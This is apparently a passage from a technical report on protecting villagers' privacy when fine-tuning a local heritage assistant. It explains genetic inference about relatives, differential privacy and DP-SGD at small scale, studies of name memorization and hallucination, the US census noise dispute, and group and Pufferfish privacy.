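Genetics is the clearest case of inferring facts about people who never took part, because inheritance follows known rules. A parent has two copies of most genes and passes one at random to each child. A particular copy therefore reaches at least one of $n$ children with probability $1-(1/2)^n$. One child carries half of a parent's copies, and four children together carry about 94%. The children's DNA alone mixes both parents' copies, but if one parent also gives a sample, researchers can work out much of the other's. The drowned ferryman had four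 children, so if they and their mother had given blood, researchers could have reconstructed most of his genome.

The Icelandic company deCODE genetics used DNA from 120,000 volunteers and detailed family trees to estimate the genotypes, or genetic variants, of about 280,000 people who had not agreed to take part. Yandell reports in *Nordic Gene Study Requires Consent* that Iceland's data protection authority ruled in 2013 that the company must seek their consent. Its founder, Kári Stefánsson, replied that the estimates were "just conjectures about people, hypotheses".

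Anyone whose language model names a person's illness could say in their defense that the model only produces probable text. Van de Weijer and colleagues argue that an estimate linked to a particular person can harm that person even if it is inaccurate. They make an exception when both parents are missing and researchers can estimate only a mixture of the two, because the result describes no real person.

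According to Petrone (2018), in *DeCode Begins BRCA2 Mutation Service in Iceland*, Iceland's regulator later accepted a compromise that let the company run the estimates internally if nobody could store or access them. *Sequence variants from whole genome sequencing a large group of Icelanders* describes how the analysis averages over all the genotypes a relative might have without keeping them. The village could not easily copy this arrangement, because deCODE discards the estimates after using them to calculate a statistic about a disease, while the association wants to keep its trained model and let people ask it questions.

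In an earlier Icelandic case, *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), a young woman wanted to keep her late father's medical records out of a planned national health database. The Supreme Court held that she could not exercise his right to refuse on his behalf, but that she could object for herself because his records might reveal hereditary traits she shared. It upheld her claim, partly because the law did too little to prevent identification. The court noted that a person's age, municipality, profession and disease might be enough to identify them without a name.

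Oral histories can expose living people in the same way. For example, one text might mention that a grandmother died of Huntington's disease. A single inherited gene causes the disease, so each of her children had a 50% chance of inheriting it. A neighbor who learns of her diagnosis from the assistant can then work out which families are at risk.

van de Weijer and colleagues recommend that researchers never estimate the genotype of someone who refused to take part, and that they first contact anyone they have not yet asked. The association could follow the same rule before training by listing the people its texts describe, asking those it can reach, and deleting passages about anyone who refuses. A search for names would miss many of them. The ferry story never names the vet's boy, but an older resident reading it would know who he is.

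## Training with differential privacy on a few hundred people

Cleaning the texts, deleting repetition and stopping early make it less likely that the assistant reveals Anna Weber's epilepsy, but nobody can say by how much. Differential privacy (DP) can put a number on how much her own texts add to the risk, and its guarantee holds even against a neighbor who knows everything about the other 299 residents. Hiding one person takes about as much random noise in a village as in a city, but a village may not have enough data to outweigh that noise, as a city easily does.

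### A few simple counts

Suppose the association wants to publish how many residents used the clinic last year, and the true number is 212. Adding or removing one resident changes the count by at most one. The association can add a random number $z$ from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

$$p(z) = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,e^{-\varepsilon |z|} .$$

Shifting $z$ by one changes this density by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the published count satisfies the definition of DP with δ = 0. At ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4 people, and it exceeds three people 5% of the time. The published figure might be 211 or 214, which is accurate enough for almost any use the association would have for it. The same noise would badly distort a count of the three residents with epilepsy.

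Each additional statistic weakens the guarantee. If the association answers ten unrelated questions and wants a total of ε = 1, it can use ε = 0.1 for each, which adds noise of about 14 people to each answer. Some tables need less noise. If every resident has one occupation, adding or removing someone changes only one of the ten occupation counts, so the association can publish all ten with noise of 1.4 people each.

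DP can therefore work well for a few simple statistics about 300 people, but fine-tuning a model is more like publishing a million statistics that each depend on every resident.

### How DP-SGD trains a model

Ordinary training repeatedly computes a gradient, a list with one number per trained weight that shows how to change the weights to lower the loss. An unusual text can produce a very large gradient and pull the model strongly toward itself. DP-SGD limits that pull and then hides what remains of it:

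1. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each privacy unit. Here the unit is one resident, so a resident's ten texts together produce one gradient.
2. Clip each gradient. If its length (its norm) is more than a chosen limit $C$, scale it down to $C$.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every number in the sum.
4. Divide by the number of units, $n$, and update the weights.
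5. Keep track of how much privacy all the steps have used so far.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, write steps 2 to 4 as one formula, which in the village's notation is

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

DP-SGD shrinks the ferryman's daughter's gradient from length $5C$ to $C$ and leaves another resident's gradient of length $0.4C$ as it is. No resident can then change the sum of the gradients by more than $C$, just as no resident could change the clinic count by more than one. The noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets how large the noise is relative to that limit.

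Step 5, privacy accounting, turns $\sigma$ and the number of steps $T$ into ε and δ. If every step uses all the residents, $T$ steps reveal as much as a single step with $\sqrt{T}$ times less noise. With $\mu = \sqrt{T}/\sigma$ and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the guarantee satisfies

$$\delta = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{2} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right).$$

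For 100 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵, solving this for $\sigma$ gives about 37 at ε = 1 and about 6 at ε = 8. A simpler and looser formula gives 49 at ε = 1, so exact accounting allows about a quarter less noise for the same privacy guarantee.

### Why δ must be far below 1/300

Suppose a procedure considers each of 300 residents independently and, with probability δ, publishes everything that resident wrote. Otherwise it publishes nothing about them. Removing one resident changes the probability of any output by at most δ, so the procedure satisfies DP with ε = 0, the strongest possible value of ε. If δ = 1/300, it exposes one resident on average, and it exposes at least one 63% of the time. If δ = 10⁻⁵, it exposes somebody in about 0.3% of releases.

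DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, so its privacy protection weakens gradually instead of failing all at once. But someone who knows only ε and δ can't rule out a complete failure with probability δ, so δ has to be small enough to make that risk acceptable.

The usual conventions tie δ to the size of the dataset, which makes it too large for a few hundred people. Hu and colleagues set $\delta = n^{-1.1}$, which is about one in 93,000 for their 33,000 emails but one in 530 for 300 residents. A fixed value such as 10⁻⁵ is safer and doesn't require much more noise. At ε = 1, raising δ from 10⁻⁵ to 1/300 would cut the noise by only about 40%. The noise that gives ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵ also gives ε ≈ 1.5 at δ = 10⁻⁹.

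### The noise at 300 people and at 300,000

Suppose the association trains a LoRA with a million weights, using all 300 residents in each of 100 steps. After the division by $n$, each weight's noise has standard deviation $\sigma C/n$. Over $d$ weights, the noise has a total length of about

$$\frac{\sigma C \sqrt{d}}{n},$$

and $\sqrt{d}$ is 1,000 here. The useful part of the update is an average of clipped gradients, so its length is at most $C$.

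| People | Noise length per update, ε = 1 | Noise length per update, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 124C | 20C |
| 300,000 | 0.12C | 0.02C |

In the village, the noise at ε = 1 is more than a hundred times as large as the signal, whereas in the city the signal can be eight times as large as the noise.

These lengths overstate the damage, though. The noise points in a new random direction at every step, so much of it cancels, while the signal from whatever the residents' texts have in common adds up. After 100 steps at ε = 1, the accumulated noise is about 1,240C long and the signal is up to 100C, so the ratio falls from 124 to about 12. Noise in most of a model's million directions also does little harm, because those directions barely affect its answers.

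For example, suppose only 1,000 directions matter and the residents' gradients agree enough to leave an average signal of 0.1C per step. After 100 steps the signal is 10C, while the noise in those directions is about 39C at ε = 1 and 6C at ε = 8. Nobody knows the right numbers for a village assistant, but these guesses suggest that the model could not learn usefully at ε = 1 and might learn something at ε = 8.

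The association could roughly halve the noise by training a rank-one LoRA like Savine's, which has 262,144 weights, because the noise is proportional to the square root of the number of trained weights. Treating each of the 3,000 texts as the unit of privacy would cut the noise tenfold but give each resident a much weaker guarantee.

Replacing DP-SGD altogether may help too. Tran, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *An exponential mechanism based on quadratic approximations for fine-tuning machine learning models*, note that DP-SGD can perform poorly in fields such as healthcare, where datasets are often small and imbalanced, and that its privacy loss builds up over training. Their method approximates the loss near the original weights with a bowl-shaped function, then randomly draws new weights, with low-loss weights more likely. Because it makes only one draw, its privacy loss does not build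 up. It was competitive with DP-SGD on images of handwritten digits and on hospital data.

The method still works less well on small datasets. Its preference for good weights is weaker when one record can change the average loss more, and the bound on that change is proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the minimum size of the dataset. With 300 people instead of 300,000, the preference is 1,000 times weaker for the same ε. The method also assumes that the new data resemble the data the model first trained on, which may not be true of a village dialect.

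### Learning from a few people who agree

A result in learning theory seems to contradict all this. Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi (2021), in *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling*, proved that for a broad class of problems the number of people needed does not grow with the complexity of what the program learns. Up to a constant factor, about

$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

people are enough, provided that each of them contributes enough examples. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ this is 11.5, so the village would have plenty of people even if the constant were ten. Earlier researchers had conjectured that such a bound was impossible, though in a somewhat different setting. Ghazi and colleagues also showed that hardly any improvement on it is possible.

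Their method replaces the averaging of gradients with a vote. Each person's examples train a separate model, and a program counts how many people ended up with each one. It can then add Laplace noise to the counts and publish the winner if its noisy count passes a threshold. A model with a single vote must almost never pass, because publishing it would expose the person behind it. One suitable threshold is

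$$1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta} \approx 11.8 ,$$

which a single vote passes with probability 10⁻⁵. If 200 residents vote for the same model, it wins easily, and the result looks almost the same with 199.

Getting people's models to match exactly is the hard part, since no two people have the same data. Ghazi and colleagues use each person's data to assign a probability to every candidate model. Everyone then draws a candidate using the same random numbers, so two people with similar probabilities nearly always draw the same model.

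The theorem's assumptions don't fit the village's texts. It assumes that everyone's examples are drawn independently from one shared distribution, but the ferryman's daughter writes about the ferry and Anna writes about her seizures. The number of examples each person needs also grows with the complexity of the problem, and ten short texts are very few for learning to write. The theorem also concerns rules that sort things into two classes, which is very different from generating text. Even for such rules, the general method's running time can grow exponentially with the problem's complexity, although Ghazi and colleagues give faster versions for many common algorithms.

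Voting could still work for questions most of the village agrees on. Each resident's texts could count as a vote for one of two dialect spellings, and the winning spelling would get far more than 12 votes. A saying that only the ferryman's four children use would get four votes and pass the threshold about once in 5,000 tries.

### A Munich hospital's test of DP

The most relevant experiment with real private text used German records from the orthopedics department of the Technical University of Munich's university hospital. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 discharge summaries, and to fill in five fields, such as whether a tumor was malignant, from 2,553 pathology reports on bone and soft-tissue tumors. They also fine-tuned models to sort about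 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages into 52 types.

The researchers tested whether the model would learn names that appeared in its input records but never in the answers it was trained to give. They mostly used the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, trained with LoRA, and set the differential privacy parameters to δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε between 2 and 8.

| Collection | Training texts | Score before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After DP fine-tuning, ε = 6 | Share of the improvement kept |
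|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial documents | 27,636 | 0.121 | 0.872 | 0.748 | 84% |
| Discharge summaries | about 21,000 | 0.523 | 0.715 | 0.699 | 92% |
| Pathology reports | 2,041 | 0.289 | 0.862 | 0.551 | 46% |

DP lowered scores slightly on the summaries and much more on the pathology reports, which are the closest in number to the village's 3,000 texts. This is consistent with how noise affects training, since the pathology model had a tenth as many texts to average over. But the scores aren't directly comparable. The summaries' score measures how similar a plan's wording and meaning are to the real plan's, so a plan with the wrong drug in it could still score well. The pathology score counts correct fields and is stricter.

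#### Names recovered after each method

To test for leakage, the researchers gave a model the 50 tokens that came before a name in a record and checked whether it produced the name. The fine-tuned model and the original model each got only one name right in the summaries when they gave their most probable continuation. Adding the name's first letter to the prompt made the test easier. The researchers also counted how often the model produced any name from the collection, even one that was wrong for that record.

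The study compared DP with three methods that offer no formal guarantee. Unlearning trains the finished model to give listed names a lower probability, and regularization does the same during fine-tuning. Preference training shows the finished model pairs of texts, one with names and one without, and rewards it for preferring the one without. The table gives the results for the discharge summaries, counting every occurrence of a name.

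| Method | Score | Correct names, first letter given | Any name from the collection, no letter given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.523 | 25 | 1,940 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.715 | 91 | 1,604 |
| DP, ε = 2 | 0.691 | 43 | 1,143 |
| DP, ε = 6 | 0.699 | 30 | 161 |
| Unlearning | 0.673 | 31 | 1,587 |
| Regularization | 0.677 | 6,841 | 5,388 |
| Preference training | 0.708 | 31 | 1,163 |
| DP, ε = 6, then preference training | 0.682 | 34 | 155 |

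The last column, where DP looks impressive, is a poor measure of memorization. The original model had never seen the summaries and still produced 1,940 matching names, presumably because many patients and doctors have common German names. The stricter setting, ε = 2, also produced seven times as many matches as ε = 6, which makes no sense if the count mainly reflects what the model learned from the records.

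The middle column is more meaningful but less stable. When the researchers repeated the ordinary fine-tuning with five different random seeds, the models got 91, 36, 29, 36 and 36 names right. Three DP runs got 30, 31 and 21. The researchers report that the best methods cut direct memorization by about 40%, but the reduction is only about 20% without the run that got 91.

DP did worse in other tests. When the researchers sampled 32 random continuations for each prompt, the model trained with DP at ε = 6 produced 91 correct names, compared with 71 after ordinary fine-tuning and 42 after preference training. With an eight-billion-parameter model and the first-letter hint, ordinary fine-tuning gave 48 names, DP 50 and preference training 3. On the financial documents, DP barely reduced the number of names, from 3,601 to 3,563.

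There was little leakage to prevent in the pathology reports. No model's most probable continuation completed a name correctly. When the researchers looked for any identifier from the collection, the DP model produced 269, about the same as the original model's 265 and about twice the 130 after ordinary fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues suggest that the noise may have made the model less coherent, so that it produced more stray names. DP removed over half of the improvement on this small collection without any measurable benefit, at least against these attacks.

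Part of the explanation may be that the guarantee covered single records. The hospital's data didn't link records to patients, so a name that appeared in many records had little protection. Szep and colleagues make the more general point that DP hides who contributed a record, but the record can be about somebody else. In the village, a person-level guarantee for Anna would cover her own texts but not the ones in which others mention her.

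Preference training did well, especially on the larger model, but it may not be enough for the association. It works only on names that someone has already marked, and a neighbor can recognize the ferryman's family without a name. It also only teaches the model to withhold names. When the researchers introduced the prompt as a data recovery task, the preference-trained model produced about 45,000 matching names instead of about 1,200. But the original model produced about as many, so most of these were probably guesses as well.

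### Different leakage at the same ε

A weak formal guarantee may still protect people well against existing attacks. In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) added about 90 copies of a sentence containing a secret code to a dataset of 36,718 Wikipedia texts, so that the copies made up 0.25% of the data. GPT-2 models fine-tuned without DP learned to output the code in full. Fine-tuning with DP, even at a fairly high ε, sharply reduced both the model's tendency to favor the code over other candidates and the success of membership inference. Lowering ε further had little additional effect on membership inference.

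This is encouraging because DP formally protects each copy separately and gives only a very weak guarantee for a sentence with 90 copies. But the study's dataset was 12 times as large as the village's and consisted of general text on subjects the models had already learned a lot about.

Two models with the same ε can leak very different amounts. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on profiles of invented authors and tested whether each model would reveal an author's genre. They varied the number of texts per step, the number of steps and the learning rate, adjusted the noise to keep ε and δ the same, and discarded models that had learned much less than the best one. At ε = 8, some of the remaining models revealed over 80% of the genres and others hardly any. The spread grew with model size, dataset size and ε.

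Models trained with the same ε can memorize different amounts of their training data. Hu and colleagues found that memorization was higher with more texts per step, more steps and a higher learning rate. Trainers tend to raise these settings to get a better model out of a fixed ε, so a well-tuned model may expose its training data more than a mediocre one with the same guarantee. The guarantee still holds, because ε is an upper limit on privacy loss and all these models stayed below it. But a regulator can't test one model at ε = 8, find it safe, and approve every other model with ε of 8 or less.

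Choosing the training settings also uses the residents' data. Hu and colleagues followed common practice and left the resulting privacy loss out of ε. If the association trained ten versions, each at ε = 1 with δ = 10⁻⁵, and treated all of them as published, the total ε would be about 3.6. A village has no second set of residents to test settings on, so the association would do better to choose them using public texts of similar length and style.

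### When the assistant makes things up

DP can also make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI topics that mostly did not exist when GPT-J was first trained, and 231 newer articles on science. The researchers gave each model an article's title and had it write the article, then used another language model to split the result into individual claims and check them against the original.

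| Model | Supported claims, AI articles | Supported claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| DP, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| DP, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

At ε = 8, the model did no better on the AI articles than one that had not been trained on them. The differences are a few percentage points and the automatic checker is imperfect, but five computer science students who rated claims from 30 of the AI topics found a larger gap. Among the better articles, they judged 54% of the claims to be supported by the source after ordinary fine-tuning and 32% after DP fine-tuning with ε = 16.

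The usual measure of quality would have missed this, because the DP models often assigned higher probabilities to the real articles than the ordinary model did, yet got more facts wrong when they wrote their own. Ramesh and colleagues found that DP spreads a model's probability over more candidate words, including incorrect ones, so the model replaces facts it failed to learn with plausible alternatives instead of omitting them. They also found that a DP model learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the data, and that under the stricter settings even much more repetition was not enough.

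Differential privacy (DP) largely conflicts with the purpose of a heritage assistant, which is meant to preserve facts that only one resident may know. Suppose only one resident's texts record that the ferry stopped in 1968, and that without them the assistant would give that year 2% of the time. With ε = 1, the texts can raise this to at most $0.02 \times e \approx 5.4\%$. Otherwise, the assistant would name another year or avoid the question. With ε = 8, the ceiling is above 100%, so the assistant may learn the date, but the guarantee no longer prevents it from learning a resident's diagnosis either. DP applies the same limit to harmless and harmful facts that only one person knows.

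Differential privacy (DP) suits facts that many residents share, such as a flood that 40 of them describe, because the model can learn those without depending on any one account. The association could therefore use DP to train the model on the village's common knowledge and manner of speaking, and keep dates like 1968 in a timeline that the assistant looks up.

### The dispute over noise in the US census

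Government statisticians have argued for years about how much noise to add to data on small communities. From 1990 to 2010, the US Census Bureau used swapping, which exchanges records between similar nearby households. According to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *“Data Privacy” Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026), the Bureau's own tests then showed that someone could re-identify more than 52 million people in the 2010 census by linking it with commercial data. The Bureau switched to differential privacy for the 2020 census. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, writes that the Bureau chose it because it kept the figures more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack.

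The noise distorts data for small places most, because an error of 1.4 people matters more in a count of three than in a count of 212. *Impacts of Census Differential Privacy for Small-Area Disease Mapping* (Li, Coull and colleagues, 2022) compared three trial versions of the Census Bureau's system on neighborhoods in Massachusetts. All three preserved the overall patterns of inequality, but the early versions caused larger errors in estimated death rates for Black residents, whose numbers were smaller, than for white residents. The newest version largely fixed this, partly because the Bureau had weakened the privacy guarantee by raising ε for population counts from 4 to 20.82. The village would face the same choice between accuracy and privacy, with far fewer people.

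Critics argued that the noise distorted figures that decide political representation and federal funding, and Alabama sued in 2021 to stop it. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, goes further than the critics had asked in court. It bans noise, including swapping as well as DP, from all Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis statistics. The agencies must instead prefer coarsening (rounding or merging figures) and may delete figures only as a last resort. They are still legally required to keep individual answers confidential.

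Coarsening is the census equivalent of generalization, which left the village with at most 60 groups of five. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a post that other leading researchers in the field also signed, shows how coarsening can fail in a small place. A county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To hide the size of each business, a statistician publishes only totals that cover at least two of them: the combined brewing and bottling jobs in each town, the county's brewing jobs, and the county's bottling jobs. But anyone who knows one business's headcount, as an employee might, can find the other three by subtraction.

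Small places will probably lose data as a result. The North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) notes that the Census Bureau had developed its noise methods since the 1970s so that it could publish *more* about smaller places and populations. In August, the Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) warned that figures for neighborhoods and rural communities were at risk, and said that the one-year results of the American Community Survey, a large annual survey, were delayed indefinitely.

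Reports differ on what the Bureau expects. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) relied on notes by people who attended a session with Bureau officials on August 2. According to the notes, the officials conceded that they could no longer publish some data they had released before. One of them said that small groups are the hardest to protect and also "the ones who get hurt the most by disclosure avoidance". Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, reported from the same session that the Bureau is not discontinuing any data products. Both could be right if the products continue with less detail.

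The association isn't bound by the order, and its clinic count shows why it shouldn't copy the order's approach. Rounding the count to the nearest ten gives a typical error of 2.9 people, about twice that of the noise at ε = 1, and provides no privacy guarantee. If a neighbor knows that 214 other residents used the clinic and is unsure only about Anna, a published count of 220 reveals that she went, because the true number must be at least 215.

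## Protecting families and the community as a whole

A differential privacy (DP) guarantee for each resident covers Anna Weber's own texts but not her husband's letter to the clinic about her seizures. To cover that letter too, the guarantee has to apply to her whole household, or to everyone a text concerns.

### One text, one person or one household

DP training requires choosing a privacy unit. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing et al., 2020) describes how Facebook protected single actions, such as one "like", when it gave researchers figures on the links its users had shared. Facebook set the noise so that 99% of users got something close to a guarantee for all their actions together. The most active 1% got weaker protection, and in the village, the association's secretary might too. With ε = 0.1 for each text, a resident with ten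 texts has a total ε of 1, but a secretary who wrote 100 sets of minutes has a total of 10.

The privacy unit can be a block of tokens rather than a person or a text. According to Ramesh and colleagues, the unit for VaultGemma, a Google model trained with DP from the start, is a block of 1,024 tokens. One resident's ten texts total about 1,300 tokens, so they would not fit in one block.

A guarantee for one unit also gives a weaker guarantee for several. Imagine removing a household of five from the data one person at a time. At ε = 1 per person, each removal changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e \approx 2.7$ (ignoring δ), so all five removals change it by a factor of at most $e^5 \approx 148$. In general, an (ε, δ) guarantee for one person gives a group of $k$ people the guarantee

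$$\left(k\varepsilon,\ \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right).$$

Suppose the assistant would reveal a family secret 0.1% of the time if it had not been trained on the household's texts. For a household of five, training on those texts could raise that rate to at most about 15%.

This rule works for any DP procedure, so it can overstate the loss for a particular one. *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (Bobocea and Smith, 2026) uses a version of DP that fits Gaussian noise exactly. It compares the attacker's task to deciding whether a number came from a bell curve centered on 0 or one centered on μ. For the village's 100 training steps at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is about 0.268. A family of $k$ people can move the sum of the gradients $k$ times as far as one person, so its μ is $k$ times as large. An attack with a false positive rate of 1% then succeeds at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.01)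 + k\mu)$ of the time.

| People in the group | ε | Largest change in any probability | δ | Best possible attack at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 times | 0.00001 | 2% |
| 5 | 5 | 148 times | 0.0009 | 16% |
| 10 | 10 | 22,026 times | 0.13 | 64% |
| 20 | 20 | 485 million times | above 1 | 99.9% |

Every procedure satisfies a guarantee with δ above 1, including one that prints the group's letters in full. At these settings, the general rule therefore gives no meaningful guarantee for groups of 13 or more. The last column shows that the protection itself is weak, and not only that the rule's bound is loose, because the ideal attack on a kin group of 20 almost never fails. That attack needs all 20 people's texts to change the model in the same direction, which is rare for unrelated texts but less so for a family that keeps retelling the same drowning.

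The association could make the household the unit instead. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that methods for protecting individuals also extend to groups of users. All the texts from one household would then produce one clipped gradient. But 300 residents form only 60 households of five, so the noise in the average is five times as large. At ε = 1, the length of the noise in each update rises from 124 times the clipping limit to about 620 times, and for 15 kin groups of 20 it would be nearly 2,500 times. A village also can't be divided neatly into kin groups, because a married woman may belong to both her parents' family and her husband's.

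### Person-level training on the Enron emails

Protecting even one person at a time already reduces a model's performance considerably. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first systematic tests, done at about the same time as work by a separate team led by Charles. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model with LoRA on 240,173 Enron emails and treated each sender as one unit. Half the senders had written no more than two emails, but one had written 5,049, so a per-email guarantee would have given that person very little protection.

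They compared two methods. The first, group privacy, keeps at most $k$ emails per sender, trains with ordinary DP-SGD on individual emails, and adds enough noise to protect $k$ emails together. The second, user-wise DP-SGD, picks a batch of senders at each step, averages the gradients of several emails from each sender, and clips that average. It can pick different emails at the next step, so the model learns from more of each person's writing.

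The table gives the perplexity of the resulting models on emails they had not trained on. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Guarantee per sender | Group privacy | User-wise DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
| ε = 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| ε = 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| ε = 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |
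| No noise, ten emails per sender | 19.53 | 18.64 |

The choice between the two methods matters far less than how much the noise degrades the model. Even at ε = 8, which is a weak privacy guarantee, perplexity was about 50% higher than without noise. That data came from roughly 18,000 senders, 60 times the village's population, so the village should expect its model to degrade more.

Chua and colleagues also tried a method by Asi and Liu that needs less noise when people's gradients agree closely. The method would have required gradients within about a tenth of the clipping limit of one another, but in the real data they were about a full clipping limit apart. This casts doubt on the idea that agreement among a few hundred people can make up for their small number.

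A newer paper, *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (Chen, Afonja and colleagues, 2026), used far fewer people. It worked with 148 Enron employees, half the village's population, and protected each employee as a whole. To get more out of public text, which can be used without any loss of privacy, the researchers used emails from some of the employees to learn, with DP, how much of each of 16 public collections to train on. They then trained a model on that mixture and fine-tuned it with DP on the other employees' emails.

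At ε = 1, the tailored mixture gave a perplexity of 16.78, compared with 19.88 when the model trained equally on every collection. These figures can't be compared with Chua and colleagues', which come from a different model and different test emails. Choosing the mixture means learning only 16 numbers, which takes data from very few people. At ε = 2, data from 12 employees was enough to get close to the mixture the researchers found without any privacy protection.

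The village could do the same by first training on published oral histories from the region, if enough exist, and would then need less data from its residents. But the 148 employees supplied about 540 emails each, while the villagers have ten short texts each. A better mix of public data also can't supply facts that only the villagers know.

### Texts that concern several people

Chen and colleagues used only sent mail, leaving out received and forwarded messages because these have several authors and need a more complicated kind of protection. The village's data normally needs that kind of protection, since the ferry story alone concerns its teller, her parents, her uncle, her siblings and the vet's family.

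Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, give the example of an email in which Alice wishes Bob a good recovery from surgery. If a privacy guarantee links the email only to Alice because she sent it, the information about Bob's surgery is not protected. The paper's method instead links each text to everyone it concerns and guarantees each of those people that the model would be nearly the same if every text about them had different content.

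To provide this guarantee, Ganesh and colleagues first select a subset of the data in which nobody appears in more than $k$ texts, then train with enough noise to hide any $k$ texts. Finding the largest such subset is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly for large collections. A simple method that takes the texts with the fewest people first came within 2% of the best answer. But the limit itself excludes a lot of data. On 1.9 million abstracts of scientific papers, each linked to all its authors, the simple method kept only about a fifth when it allowed at most two papers per author.

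If each village text mentions two residents besides its author, each resident appears in about 30 texts. If each resident could appear in at most ten, the 300 residents would have 3,000 places between them, and since every text uses three, the association could keep at most 1,000 texts. Texts about many people would go first, and those cover the meetings, weddings and floods that make up most of the village's common history. Ganesh and colleagues saw a similar bias. Abstracts with more authors were better training material, and losing them did as much harm as cutting ε by a factor of 1.4 or more.

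Someone also has to work out who each text is about. Email headers list the senders and recipients, but an oral history has no such list.

This guarantee protects the content of the texts but not who is connected to whom. Bobocea and Smith describe an attacker who uses a model trained on messages to rank pairs of people by how likely they are to be in touch. Pairs who exchanged messages may score higher, even if every message had the same harmless content. In a village, the fact that two people write to each other could itself be a secret.

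Bobocea and Smith's own method closes the gap by hiding a person together with all of that person's connections. Its accuracy on two text-classification tasks was almost the same as with the weaker guarantee, but training a model with about 27,000 weights took five hours instead of nine minutes. So far the method handles only texts about exactly two people, and a classifier of that size is far smaller than a language model. The results suggest that the stronger guarantee need not reduce accuracy much, and Bobocea and Smith think the extra running time comes from current techniques and isn't inevitable.

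### When relatives' records give a person away

DP limits only how much your own data add to what others can learn about you, so it is most reassuring when other people's records reveal little about you. Kifer and colleagues point out that it may not hide secrets found in many people's data, such as genes shared with close relatives.

Flu is a simple case in which other people's records reveal a lot about someone. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (Song, Wang and Chaudhuri, 2016) considers publishing the number of infected people in a group without revealing whether Alice is one of them. Suppose she lives in a household of four where flu spreads so easily that either everyone catches it or nobody does, so the household's true count is four or zero. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, a published count can be up to $e^4 \approx 55$ times as likely in one case as in the other. A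 neighbor can therefore still learn whether Alice is ill, even though the noise properly protects her own record.

Group DP is the blunt solution. It requires the output to stay nearly the same when the records of a whole linked group change, so the noise has to be large enough to hide four people. Pufferfish is a more flexible definition. The data holder lists pairs of facts that an attacker must not be able to tell apart, such as $s_i$ (Alice has flu) and $s_j$ (she doesn't), and a set of plausible beliefs θ about how people's data depend on one another. For every such pair and every θ in the set, the procedure $M$ must satisfy

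$$\Pr[M(X)=w \mid s_i,\theta] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X)=w \mid s_j,\theta]$$

for every output $w$. Seeing the output can then change an attacker's odds about Alice by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, and this already includes anything that follows from her family's records. If the only beliefs in the set are ones in which everybody's data are independent, Pufferfish is the same as ordinary DP.

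Song and colleagues calculate the noise for four people whose infections are linked less closely. They assume a 50% chance that exactly two are infected and a 10% chance that all four are. Under these assumptions, learning that Alice is infected moves the likely total by at most two people. At ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise is 1.4 people under ordinary DP, 2.8 under Pufferfish and 5.7 under group DP. Noise of 2.8 people might leave a count for the whole village usable, but it would make a count for any single household unusable.

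Pufferfish's protection depends on which attacker beliefs are in the set. If the set contains every possible belief, no procedure can be both private and useful. If an attacker's real belief lies outside the set, the protection weakens depending on how far outside it is. This is a serious problem in a village, where a neighbor of forty years knows things about a family that nobody would think to account for when choosing the set.

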